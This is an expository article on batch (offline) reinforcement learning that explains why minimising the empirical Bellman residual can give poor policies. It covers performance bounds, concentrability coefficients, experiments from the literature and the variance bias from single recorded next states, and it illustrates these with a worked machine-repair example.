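# Batch reinforcement learning from fixed datasets: why minimising the empirical Bellman residual can fail to give good policies

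## Learning a policy from recorded transitions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner observes the state of a system, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds the system in a new state. It tries to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the textbook setting, it learns by trial and error, which many real systems do not permit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates, and a firm that has inherited ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. Each has to find the best new rule it can from a fixed record of past decisions and outcomes.

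Researchers call this problem batch or offline reinforcement learning, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) prefers "offline" because some writers also use "batch" for methods that keep gathering data in rounds. In the strict sense of either term, the learner receives no new data.

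One natural approach treats learning a policy as curve fitting. The values of good decisions satisfy a consistency condition called Bellman's equation, so a learner can look for the function that comes closest to satisfying it on the recorded data. This function can still give a bad policy.

### Decision processes, values and backups

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

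A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each action. Its Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal Q-function, Q∗(s, a), is the maximum of Q^π(s, a) over all policies. A policy is greedy with respect to a function Q if in each state it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Any policy that is greedy with respect to Q∗ is optimal, so many methods try to learn Q∗ and then choose actions by comparing its values in each state.

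Bellman operators connect the value of one step to the value of the next. Each takes a function Q and returns a new one:

(T∗Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_b Q(s', b)

(T^πQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) Q(s', π(s'))

T∗ uses the value of the best action in the next state, while T^π uses the value of the action that the policy π chooses there. Both are contractions, meaning that applying either one to two functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. T∗ therefore leaves exactly one function unchanged, Q∗, and T^π leaves only Q^π unchanged. The Bellman equations are T∗Q∗ = Q∗ and T^πQ^π = Q^π.

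In this example, a workshop machine is either good or worn, and each day someone runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 5 and leaves it good with probability 0.8 and worn otherwise. Running a worn machine earns 2 and leaves it worn. Repair costs 3 if the machine is worn and nothing if it is good, and either way the machine is good the next day. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the second column below gives the current guess at Q.

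| State, action | Guess Q | T∗Q | T∗Q − Q | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 20 | 21.56 | 1.56 | 37.8 |
| good, repair | 15 | 18 | 3 | 34.0 |
| worn, run | 10 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 29.9 |
| worn, repair | 12 | 15 | 3 | 31.0 |

The entry for running a good machine uses the best value the guess gives for each possible next state, which is 20 if the machine stays good and 12 if it wears. Then T∗Q = 5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 12) = 21.56. Practitioners call this calculation a backup. If the policy π always runs the machine, the worn state counts for 10 instead of 12, so T^πQ = 21.2.

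The guess is far below Q∗ in every row, but its greedy policy (run when good, repair when worn) is already optimal. A greedy policy depends only on how Q ranks the actions within each state, so the size of the errors in Q does not by itself determine how good the policy is.

### What a batch learner has, and what it lacks

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study a clean version of the batch problem. The learner receives n transitions (s, a, r, s'). Each pair (s, a) is an independent draw from a data distribution μ, r is the reward, and s' is one draw from P(· | s, a). Real logs are messier, and Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, start from a single long trajectory, such as one recorded from an industrial system running under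 its existing controller.

Importance sampling evaluates a new policy without using value functions. It weights each recorded trajectory by how much likelier that trajectory is under the new policy than under the old one, then averages the rewards. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this estimate is right on average, but that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the weight is a product with one factor per decision. In their example, there is one state and the old policy chose between two actions at random. A handful of records is enough to learn both rewards, but importance sampling gives weight only to trajectories that match the new policy at every step. For a fixed sequence of 20 actions, that is about one trajectory in a million. Learning a Q-function avoids this problem because it pools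 all records that pass through the same state, however the system got there.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Difference of Convex Functions Programming for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties, the representation problem and the sample problem. The representation problem is that Q can be too large to store as a table. The workshop machine needs a table of four numbers, but a system with continuous measurements has no finite table. The learner therefore has to describe Q with a moderate number of coefficients, for instance as a weighted sum of d given features, and the set of Q-functions it can describe this way is its function class. It also has to generalise, because the records are usually scattered very sparsely over the states and actions where Q needs a value, as Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) point out in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*.

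The sample problem is that the learner cannot compute the operator T∗, which requires the probabilities P, because the log contains only outcomes. An entry for running the good machine has a reward of 5 and a single next state. From that entry the learner can compute 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 if the machine stayed good, or 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8 if it wore. The exact value of T∗Q is 21.56, the average of these two figures weighted by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. One record therefore gives an unbiased estimate of T∗Q at its own state and action, but in a large state space the same state seldom appears twice, so there are usually no repeated estimates to average.

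A simulator mostly removes this problem. It produces a next state for any state and action on request, so the learner can draw a hundred next states from the same pair and average over them. Piot and colleagues note that the number of draws then controls the remaining error. Jiang and Xie explain why the applications that most need batch learning tend to lack a simulator. In clinical trials, online teaching and recommendation systems, patients, students and users are part of the environment, and human psychology and biology are hard to simulate accurately.

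### The Bellman residual as a loss function

The Bellman residual of Q, often called the Bellman error, is the difference T∗Q − Q at a state-action pair. To evaluate a given policy π, we replace T∗ with T^π. The fourth column of the table lists the residuals of the guess. If T∗Q − Q is zero everywhere, Q satisfies Bellman's equation, so Q = Q∗.

To compare candidate functions one needs a single number, and the usual choice is a norm weighted by a distribution μ over state-action pairs:

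‖T∗Q − Q‖_μ = the square root of Σ μ(s, a) × ((T∗Q)(s, a) − Q(s, a))²

Some authors average absolute values instead of squares. The norm also depends on the weights, and is 2.66 when the four rows of the table are weighted equally. Suppose instead that the log comes from a workshop that always ran the machine when it was good and repaired it when it was worn. In the long run, five-sixths of the entries record running a good machine and one-sixth record repairing a worn one, so the norm falls to 1.88. The other two rows have zero weight, so their residuals don't affect the norm. If μ puts some weight on every pair, Q∗ is the only function that brings the norm to zero.

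The learner cannot compute this norm, because T∗ is out of its reach. What it can compute from the log is the naive empirical residual, which puts the one recorded next state in place of the average over next states:

(1/n) Σ_i (Q(s_i, a_i) − r_i − γ max_b Q(s'_i, b))²

Piot et al. (2014) prove that minimising the residual over a finite sample of state-action pairs controls its norm under μ, but their proof assumes that T∗Q can be computed exactly at each sampled pair. In *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016) observe that the log provides this exact value when the dynamics are deterministic, because the recorded next state is the only possible one. When the dynamics are random, the residual computed from the log differs from the exact one, because squaring each noisy difference before averaging adds a term that more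 data do not remove.

In supervised learning, where a program learns to predict labels from examples, one minimises a loss over a function class and checks the result on held-out examples. Reinforcement learning has no labels, since nobody records the true value of Q∗ at any state. Jiang and Xie write that "a consistent and 'global' loss function is what RL is missing". The naive empirical residual is appealing because it looks like such a loss. It is a single expression in Q and the data, gradient descent can be applied to it with any differentiable function class, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) writes residual minimisation in the standard form of empirical risk minimisation.

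Minimising the Bellman residual also appeals to statisticians because it starts from a risk to minimise. Antos and colleagues contrast it with least-squares temporal-difference learning, an older method that picks Q so that the differences r + γQ(s', π(s')) − Q(s, a) have zero average correlation with each feature. The usual theory of learning from samples does not apply directly to that method because it does not start from a risk. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, add that with a restricted function class, repeated backups may never settle, whereas a suitable descent method on the residual still converges to stationary points. A small enough residual, under a distribution that covers the right states and actions, is also guaranteed to limit how much reward the greedy policy can lose.

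Guarantees for batch methods usually rest on assumptions about the function class as well as the data. Two such assumptions are realisability, meaning that the class contains the true Q-function, and Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Chen and Jiang remark that realisability can suffice as the only condition on the class when the learner can draw several next states from the same state, which requires a simulator. Their own guarantees for batch learning also assume completeness.

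### Where the method came from

Residual minimisation is older than batch reinforcement learning. Antos and colleagues trace it back at least to Schweitzer and Seidmann (1985), who proposed it for approximating values in a finite decision process with known rewards and transition probabilities, so no sampling problem arises. Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) applied the idea to reinforcement learning with function approximation, using gradient descent on the mean squared residual. Lee and Yang describe the method's appeal as guaranteed, though possibly slow, convergence. Baird also identified the problem with using a single next state and proposed drawing two independent next states for each state-action pair, which a fixed log cannot supply.

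In 2005, Ernst and colleagues gave the batch problem its now familiar form, which is to compute a policy in a single step from a whole set of recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state), with no particular assumption about how the records arose. Their algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, runs a sequence of regressions, each onto targets computed from the previous estimate, instead of minimising the Bellman residual. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, in an article that appeared in print in 2008, returned to the residual and added an auxiliary function to the loss to cancel the noise term. With linear features, their corrected loss gives the same answer as least-squares temporal-difference learning, a method already in use.

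All of that work on the corrected loss used T^π to estimate the value of one policy at a time, with policy improvement as a separate step. In 2014, Piot and colleagues minimised the residual of T∗ directly. They treated learning from sampled transitions without a simulator as a separate case, which they called "the batch scenario", and acknowledged that the bias there is uncontrolled. They guessed that almost nobody had studied the objective since Baird because it is non-convex. Twelve years later, Lee and Yang still describe residual minimisation for finding policies as scarcely explored, compared with a large literature on valuing a fixed policy.

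Minimising the naive empirical residual can fail for several reasons. Randomness in the next state biases the objective, and a longer log does not remove the bias. Where transitions are missing, a function can satisfy Bellman's equation on every record and still be far from the true values. Errors at successive states can cancel, so residuals can be small even when value errors are large. The maximum over actions makes the objective non-convex, so descent may stop early or progress slowly. The maximum also includes actions that never appear in the log. The data do not constrain Q for these actions, so their values may be too high and the greedy policy may choose them.

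## What a small Bellman residual guarantees about the policy

A batch learner that minimises the Bellman residual learns a Q-function f and acts by its greedy policy π_f. The goal is a high J(π_f), where J(π) is the expected discounted reward that a policy π collects from the starting states. The argument for the method is that the loss J(π∗) − J(π_f), where π∗ is an optimal policy, is at most a constant times the size of the residual. This bound holds for every function f, however the learner found it, and needs no assumption about the function class. The proof is short, but most of its steps loosen the bound, and this looseness explains much of what goes wrong in experiments.

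### The error in valuing a fixed policy

Suppose someone uses f to predict how well a fixed policy π will do. The prediction, J_f(π), is the average of f(s_0, π(s_0)) over the starting states s_0. Its error depends on the residual at the states and actions that π visits, with early visits counting for more. The share of its visits that π pays to a pair (s, a) is

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

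where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Write avg(π, g) for the average of a function g with these shares as weights. Then

J_f(π) − J(π) = avg(π, f − T^πf) / (1 − γ)

To see why, follow a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on under π. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average on the right into a discounted sum over time steps. Each step contributes f at the current pair, minus the reward, minus γ times f at the next pair. The reward terms sum to −J(π). The other terms are

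f(s_0, a_0) − γ f(s_1, a_1) + γ f(s_1, a_1) − γ² f(s_2, a_2) + γ² f(s_2, a_2) − …

and everything cancels except f(s_0, a_0), whose average is J_f(π). Researchers call this a telescoping argument.

In the workshop example, suppose the machine starts out good, and π runs it when good and repairs it when worn. With γ = 0.9, the pair "good, run" accounts for 0.847 of the discounted visits and "worn, repair" for 0.153. The guess for Q had residuals T∗Q − Q of 1.56 and 3 at those pairs, so their average weighted by visits is 1.78. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 17.8. This equals the error in the guess, since the true value of a good machine is 37.8 and the guessed value was 20.

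The identity is exact and uses signed residuals, so a positive residual at one state-action pair can offset a negative one at another. It also concerns only the average prediction at the starting states. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that, at individual pairs, a function with lower absolute residuals need not have a lower value error.

### The loss of the greedy policy

To compare π_f with π∗, add and subtract the two predictions that f makes:

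J(π∗) − J(π_f) = [J(π∗) − J_f(π∗)] + [J_f(π∗) − J_f(π_f)] + [J_f(π_f) − J(π_f)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_f takes the action with the highest f in every state. The telescoping identity handles the other two. It turns J(π∗) − J_f(π∗) into the average of T^π∗f − f over the visits of π∗, divided by 1 − γ. Putting T∗ in place of T^π∗ can only increase this average, since T∗ uses the best next action according to f. For π_f the same replacement changes nothing, because π_f already takes that action. The result is

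J(π∗) − J(π_f) ≤ ( avg(π∗, T∗f − f) + avg(π_f, f − T∗f) ) / (1 − γ)

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q∗ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the inequality in this form, with any comparison policy in place of π∗. When T∗f − f is positive at a state-action pair, the value f assigns to that pair is too low given its own estimates for the next state. The greedy policy can therefore lose reward either because f underestimates the actions the optimal policy takes or because it overestimates those π_f takes.

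The workshop guess shows how much the signs matter. Its greedy policy is already optimal, so π_f and π∗ make the same visits, the two averages cancel and the bound is exactly zero, even though every residual is at least 1.56. Now exchange the two values in the worn row, so that f prefers to run a worn machine:

| State, action | f | T∗f | T∗f − f | Visits of π∗ | Visits of π_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
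| good, run | 20 | 21.56 | 1.56 | 0.847 | 0.357 |
| good, repair | 15 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| worn, run | 12 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.643 |
| worn, repair | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.153 | 0 |

The greedy policy never repairs the machine. Starting from a good machine, it earns 30.7 instead of 37.8, a loss of 7.1. The residual averages 2.08 over the visits of π∗ and 1.07 over the visits of π_f. The bound subtracts the second average from the first, which gives 10 × (2.08 − 1.07) = 10.1. Most analyses replace the residuals by their absolute values, which turns the minus into a plus and raises the bound to 31.6.

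### From the policies' visits to the data

A batch learner cannot compute either average, because it does not know which states π∗ visits or, without a model, which states π_f visits. A bound can avoid both averages by requiring a small residual at every state and action. Xie and Jiang credit this worst-case version to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). In a recent form by Lee and Yang, the greedy policy's Q-function differs from Q∗ at every state and action by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the square root of the summed squared residuals. Because the sum runs over every state and action, the bound contains no constant for how well the data cover the process, but the sum is also impractical to compute in a large state space.

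The alternative is to measure the residual on the data distribution μ and pay for the difference. Define the concentrability coefficient of a policy as the largest ratio between its visits and the data:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Since d^π(s, a) is never more than C(π) μ(s, a), the average of any non-negative quantity over the visits of π is at most C(π) times its average over the data. Apply this to the squared residual. An average of absolute values is at most the root of the average square, so

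J(π∗) − J(π_f) ≤ ( √C(π∗) + √C(π_f) ) / (1 − γ) × ‖T∗f − f‖_μ

If we use absolute residuals instead of squared ones, the same argument gives a bound with C(π∗) + C(π_f), without the square roots, multiplied by the average absolute residual on the data.

If the workshop log weights all four pairs equally, C(π∗) is 3.39 and C(π_f) is 2.57. The residual of the swapped function has norm 3.04, which gives a bound of 105. This bound is uninformative because rewards lie between −3 and 5 and two policies can therefore differ by at most 80. But the swapped function is a crude guess, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the norm of the residual. On the same log, any function whose residual norm is a thousand times smaller has a greedy policy within about 0.1 of optimal.

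This guarantee is a strong argument for minimising the residual. If the function class contains Q∗, the smallest possible residual is zero, and if the data also cover every policy the class can produce, any function with zero residual has an optimal greedy policy. If the class only contains a function within ε of Q∗ at every state-action pair, that function's residuals are at most (1 + γ)ε, because T∗ is a contraction. The bound for residual minimisation contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, only once, whereas the standard bounds for iterative methods contain its square. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

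In the sampling guarantee of Piot and colleagues, the gap between the average residual on N sampled pairs and the true average under μ shrinks roughly as 1/√N for deterministic processes and linear functions of d features. This holds with high probability for all functions in the class at once, but the constants are large. With 8 features, 4 actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a million samples, their bound on the gap in the average absolute residual is 5.7 at 95 per cent confidence, which is far too loose to certify a residual of 0.01.

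### What the coefficient measures

A coefficient of 1 means that the data have the same distribution as the policy's own visits, while a coefficient of 25 means that some state-action pair's share of the policy's visits is 25 times its share of the data. Moving from the data distribution to the policy's can increase the norm of the residual by a factor of at most the square root of C(π).

The largest ratio is often too pessimistic a measure of that growth, because a gap in coverage does harm only where some function in the class has a large residual. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) therefore defines the coefficient as the largest factor by which the mean squared residual of any function in the class grows from the data to the policy. For linear functions, Jiang and Xie show that under Bellman completeness this version can stay finite when C(π)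 is infinite. The data then have to vary in every feature direction that occurs in the states the policy visits, but they need not contain every state.

Xie and Jiang keep the ratio d^π/μ but replace its maximum with the average of its square under μ, which is never larger. They also measure coverage over all time steps together, whereas most earlier analyses compared the data with the policy's state distribution at each step separately. Their example is a long chain of states with a single action, where the data follow the only possible policy. The combined coefficient is 1 because the data and the policy have the same overall distribution. Comparing each step separately gives at least 1/(1 − γ), because the policy is in a single state at each step while the data are spread along the whole chain.

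### A constant that depends on the learned policy

Piot and colleagues use the same kind of bound to justify minimising the residual of T∗. For any exponent p ≥ 1, with Q∗ − Q^π_f averaged over any distribution of interest, they prove

‖Q∗ − Q^π_f‖_p ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( (C(π_f) + C(π∗)) / 2 )^(1/p) × ‖T∗f − f‖_p,μ

Here the p-norm is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the absolute values, and the coefficients count visits from the distribution of interest.

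The coefficient C(π_f) depends on f through the greedy policy π_f, so minimising the residual need not minimise the bound. A change in f that lowers the residual can make the greedy policy visit state-action pairs that are rare in the data. Consider again the workshop that always ran good machines and repaired worn ones. For the original guess, both coefficients are 1.02. For the swapped function, C(π_f) is infinite because the log has no record of anyone running a worn machine.

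It is reasonable to require that the data cover π∗, since nobody can learn a good policy from data that contain nothing about it. Requiring the data to cover π_f is harder to justify because, as Jiang and Xie point out, the learned policy is random and the analyst has no direct control over it. The usual solution is to assume that the data cover every policy the function class can produce, and to put the largest of these policies' coefficients into the bound. This can make the bound useless. In a tree-shaped process, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the largest coefficient is at least the number of sequences, whatever the data. With two actions and 20 steps, that is more than a million.

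Jiang and Xie describe processes in which each transition probability P(s' | s, a) is the inner product of d features of (s, a) and d features of s'. For any such process, some data distribution keeps every coefficient below d times the number of actions, however many states there are. But a learner with a fixed log cannot choose its data, which may not resemble that distribution.

### A bound of 25 out of 100

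Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, found a setting in which C(π_f) drops out. They search over policies instead of Q-functions. For each policy π, they measure the residual T∗v_π − v_π, where v_π is the policy's true value function, the expected discounted reward of following π from each state. At each state, the residual is the expected discounted reward gained by taking the best action once and then returning to π. It is never negative, so a plain average can serve as the objective.

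Their bound follows from the argument above. The bracket J_f(π_f) − J(π_f) measured how far f misjudged its own policy. Here the value function is exact for the policy in question, so that error is zero and only the visits of π∗ remain:

J(π∗) − J(π) ≤ C(π∗)/(1 − γ) × average residual

Suppose γ = 0.99, the coefficient is 25, the average residual is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The residual is then 1 per cent of the largest single-step reward, but the one-term bound is 100 × 25 × 0.01 = 25, a quarter of the most any policy can be worth. For a learned Q-function with both coefficients at 25, the two-term bound with absolute residuals is 50. With a coefficient of 100, the one-term bound reaches 100 and rules nothing out.

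A policy can lose a lot of value even when the average residual is small, because an average over the data gives little weight to states the data seldom reach. Suppose that a group of states accounts for 1 per cent of the data and a quarter of the optimal policy's visits, and that the residual is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The residual then averages 0.01 over the data and 0.25 over the visits of π∗. Dividing 0.25 by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives 25.

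The workshop is a small example of this. The policy that always runs the machine is worth 7.1 less than the optimum when the machine starts good. Its residual is zero at a good machine, because a single day's repair would not help, and 4.64 at a worn machine, which is the gain from repairing once. A learner that weights only the starting state therefore measures an average residual of zero for this policy. If it instead gives a fraction α of the weight to the optimal policy's visits and the rest to the starting state, the average residual is 0.71α and the coefficient is 1/α. The bound then equals the loss of 7.1 for every positive α, even though the average residual is 0.028 at α = 1/25.

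### Geist, Piot and Pietquin's experiment

Geist and colleagues compared this residual method with direct policy search, which adjusts a policy to maximise its average value v_π over the same sampling distribution. Residual minimisation looks better going by the bounds, because the only general guarantee they knew of for policy search has the same coefficient but contains 1/(1 − γ) squared. They caution that the two bounds are hard to compare because their error terms differ. The error term for the residual method is the residual itself, which may include a further factor of the horizon, while the error term for policy search mainly measures how close the search came to a local optimum.

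The experiment used 100 random decision processes, each with 30 states, 4 actions and 2 possible next states for every state and action. The reward was zero except in a random tenth of the states, where it lay between 1 and 2, and γ was 0.99. Policies chose actions at random, with probabilities that depended on 8 binary features of the state, 3 of which were active in each state. Both methods took 1,000 gradient steps of fixed size, with gradients computed exactly from the known transition probabilities.

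The first experiment used a uniform distribution over states both to sample data and to judge the policies. Residual minimisation and policy search, which maximises value, each succeeded at what they optimised. Minimising the residual also brought the policy's value closer to the optimum, as the bound predicts, but much less effectively than policy search did. Under policy search, the residual sometimes rose as the policy improved. A plot of the shortfall in value against the residual for every run showed that a large increase in the residual could be an efficient way to reach a better policy.

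They then sampled states from the distribution that the optimal policy π∗ visits, which reduces the coefficient to 1 but is possible only if π∗ is already known. The two methods now performed about equally well, because the residual method improved while policy search did not improve significantly.

Their last experiment varied the coefficient directly. They judged policies from a single starting state and sampled states from a mixture, with weight α on the distribution of states the optimal policy visits and 1 − α on the starting state. This made the coefficient exactly 1/α, and they tried every whole number from 1 to 25. Policy search's shortfall in value, averaged over the 1,000 steps, did not change with the coefficient. The residual method's shortfall matched policy search's when the coefficient was 1, grew sharply as the coefficient rose, and levelled off where the method no longer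 improved on its initial policy. Throughout, the residual method reached a lower residual than policy search, measured at the starting state, so it was optimising its objective successfully even where its policies were worse.

Most of the difficulties of batch learning are absent here, which leaves the weighting of states as the cause. The gradients are exact, which amounts to unlimited simulation, so there is no sampling noise. Random next states cause no bias, because v_π is the true value function of a real policy and the objective is a plain average. No data are missing either, because at every coefficient tested the sampling distribution gives some weight to each state that the optimal policy visits.

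Mismatch matters only when some residual remains. If the policy class contained an optimal policy and the optimiser were perfect, the residual would be zero, and so would its product with a coefficient of 25, making the sampling weights irrelevant. With 8 features for 30 states, the class was too small to contain every policy, so some residual generally had to remain, and the weights determined where. The score also averages over all 1,000 steps, so it penalises slow progress as well as a poor final policy. Geist and colleagues accept that their optimiser was simple, but argue that a better one would change how fast a method lowers its objective and have little effect on the shortfall that accompanies a given residual.

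The study's test problems, with thirty states and random connections, are also very different from a hospital or a pricing system. As Lee and Yang note, the residual they study is not the one a batch learner minimises, because computing v_π for a new policy requires a model or fresh trials. A learned Q-function need not be the value function of any policy, so its bound also contains C(π_f). I would expect mismatch to do at least as much harm when learning a Q-function, though the experiment does not test this. Maximising the mean value, which did so well in the study, is also unavailable to a batch learner because it requires trying policies out.

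### Later tests with learned Q-functions

Saleh and Jiang (2019), in *Deterministic Bellman Residual Minimization*, tested the version that matters for batch learning, minimising the residual of a Q-function represented by a small neural network. They used three standard control problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain-Car), balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). All three are deterministic, so the bias is again absent. They compared the method with Q-learning, which moves Q towards targets that it treats as fixed.

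When each method collected its own data as it learned, residual minimisation clearly beat Q-learning on Cart-Pole. On the other two problems, it reached much lower residuals than Q-learning, but its policies were of similar quality.

When both methods learned from data that neither had collected, Q-learning performed much as before, but residual minimisation became significantly worse on Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car and failed completely on Acrobot. Saleh and Jiang conjecture that this happened because the data did not match what the learned policy itself visits. Their evidence is less clean than that of Geist and colleagues, because data gathered by another policy may lack some actions altogether, and the experiment does not separate the effect of missing actions from that of rare ones.

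They tried a remedy that follows from the theory, raising the exponent in the loss from 2 to 10 so that the largest residuals dominate wherever they occur. The bound of Piot and colleagues raises the coefficient to the power 1/p, so a coefficient of 25 multiplies the residual by 5 at p = 2 and by only 1.4 at p = 10. With the higher exponent, the method learned a non-trivial policy on Acrobot and still did reasonably well on the other two problems. However, the optimisation problem is harder and may need more data. The norm of the residual is also larger at p = 10, which offsets part of the improvement in the bound.

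## The bias that comes from seeing one next state

The naive empirical residual differs from the true residual norm ‖T∗Q − Q‖_μ because the log contains a finite sample of state-action pairs, and because it records only one next state for each pair. More data reduces the first error but not the second, which can make a learner choose the wrong action however long the log is.

### The error from sampling pairs

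Suppose the learner could compute T∗Q exactly at any pair it sampled. It would draw N pairs from μ and minimise the average residual over them. With few pairs, a flexible function class could lead to ordinary overfitting, where the residual is small at the sampled pairs but large elsewhere.

The sampling guarantee of Piot and colleagues for finite deterministic processes limits this overfitting. Their functions are weighted sums of d features, with values no larger than R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward. There are N_A actions. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the class satisfies

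average |T∗Q − Q| under μ ≤ average |T∗Q − Q| over the sample + (2 R_max / (1 − γ)) × √ε(N)

ε(N) = ( h (ln(2N/h) + 1) + ln(4/η) ) / N, with h = 2 N_A (d + 1)

The number h comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the residuals, a measure of how flexible a function class is. It depends on the number of features and actions but not on the number of states, so the bound requires no more samples for a process with a billion states than for one with a thousand. The extra term falls only as about 1/√N. With 8 features, 4 actions and a million samples, the bound is 5.7, and reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly six billion samples.

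Piot and colleagues extend the result to continuous states and random transitions, if the features vary smoothly and each action leads to states within a fixed distance. The learner must still know T∗Q exactly at each sampled pair, which means averaging over every possible next state.

In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization*, Maillard, Munos and colleagues (2010) use a simulator to avoid this bias when estimating the value of a fixed policy with linear features. For each of n sampled states, the simulator returns the reward and two independent next states. Each next state gives a temporal difference, and the product of the two is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman residual at that state. The function that minimises the average of these products has a true squared residual at most order 1/√n above the smallest in the class.

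The theorem requires features that are linearly independent under μ and a sample above a certain size. With too few samples, the objective may have no minimum, because the product of two differences can be negative. The rate is slower than the (log n)/n of ordinary least squares, and Maillard and colleagues leave open whether a faster one is possible. They remark that people often believed minimising the empirical residual was roughly equivalent to minimising the true one, although nobody had proved it. Their proof assumes the learner has a simulator. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* ranks this as the strongest of the usual sampling assumptions, and one that logged data cannot satisfy.

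### The variance term

With one next state per record, the learner computes the target y = r + γ max_b Q(s', b). Averaged over the possible next states, y equals (T∗Q)(s, a). The difference that the naive empirical residual squares therefore splits into two parts:

Q(s, a) − y = [ Q(s, a) − (T∗Q)(s, a) ] + [ (T∗Q)(s, a) − y ]

Square both sides and average over s'. The first bracket does not depend on s', so its square is unchanged. The second bracket averages to zero, so the cross term disappears, and the average of its square is the variance of y. Averaging over the pairs in μ then gives

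expected naive residual = ‖T∗Q − Q‖²_μ + average over μ of Var( r + γ max_b Q(s', b) )

The left side, the naive loss, is the value that the naive empirical residual approaches as the log grows. The right side does not depend on the number of records.

In the workshop example, running a good machine gave a target of 23 with probability 0.8 and 15.8 with probability 0.2, against a guess of 20. The average squared difference is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 17.64 = 10.73. The true residual at that pair is 1.56, which squares to 2.43. The other 8.29 is variance in the target, so more than three-quarters of what the learner measures does not reflect how well the guess satisfies Bellman's equation.

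Jiang and Xie compare this with ordinary regression, which has the same decomposition. If h(X) predicts a label Y, the expected squared error is the average over X of (E[Y | X] − h(X))² + Var(Y | X). The variance can be large, but it is the same for every h, so the function with the smallest expected squared error is also the one closest to E[Y | X].

In the naive loss, the label y depends on Q, the function being fitted, so a learner can lower its loss by choosing a Q that makes the labels less variable. Chen and Jiang describe the result as wrongly penalising functions whose values vary a lot across the possible next states. Regression onto targets computed from a frozen earlier estimate avoids this penalty, because those targets don't change with the Q being fitted.

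Duan, Jin and Li (2021) point out in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty does not fade as Q approaches Q∗. At Q∗, a good machine is worth 37.8 and a worn one 31.0. The true residual is zero everywhere, but the variance at "good, run" is still 5.96. Functions near Q∗ with a smaller gap between the two states can therefore have a lower naive loss than Q∗.

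Recording a system more often can worsen this bias. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) studies systems that move randomly in continuous time. Over a short interval Δt, such a system typically drifts by an amount proportional to Δt but fluctuates randomly by an amount proportional to √Δt. Comparing a change in value with a rate of reward requires dividing the change by Δt, which gives a result whose variance grows as 1/Δt. As the interval shrinks, the variance term grows without limit and dominates the residual.

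### Wrong choices from unlimited data

A standard textbook example shows the effect in a process small enough to solve by hand. Each episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There are no decisions to make, and since episodes are short, γ can be 1. The true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

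Suppose the log is unlimited and the learner stores a separate value for each state. Two kinds of transition involve B. Those from A to B contribute (V(B) − V(A))², which pulls V(B) towards V(A), and those from B to the end contribute (1 − V(B))², which pulls it towards 1. They occur equally often, so with V(A) = 1/2 the total is smallest at V(B) = 3/4. By the same reasoning V(C) = 1/4, and V(A) stays at 1/2, halfway between them.

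| Per episode | True values (1/2, 1, 0) | Minimiser (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0 | 1/16 |
| Variance at A | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Naive loss | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Minimising the naive loss brings the estimated values of B and C closer together, which introduces errors at both states. The log contains correct targets for B and C, since their own transitions are deterministic, but the loss also uses the data from A to adjust the values of the states that follow it.

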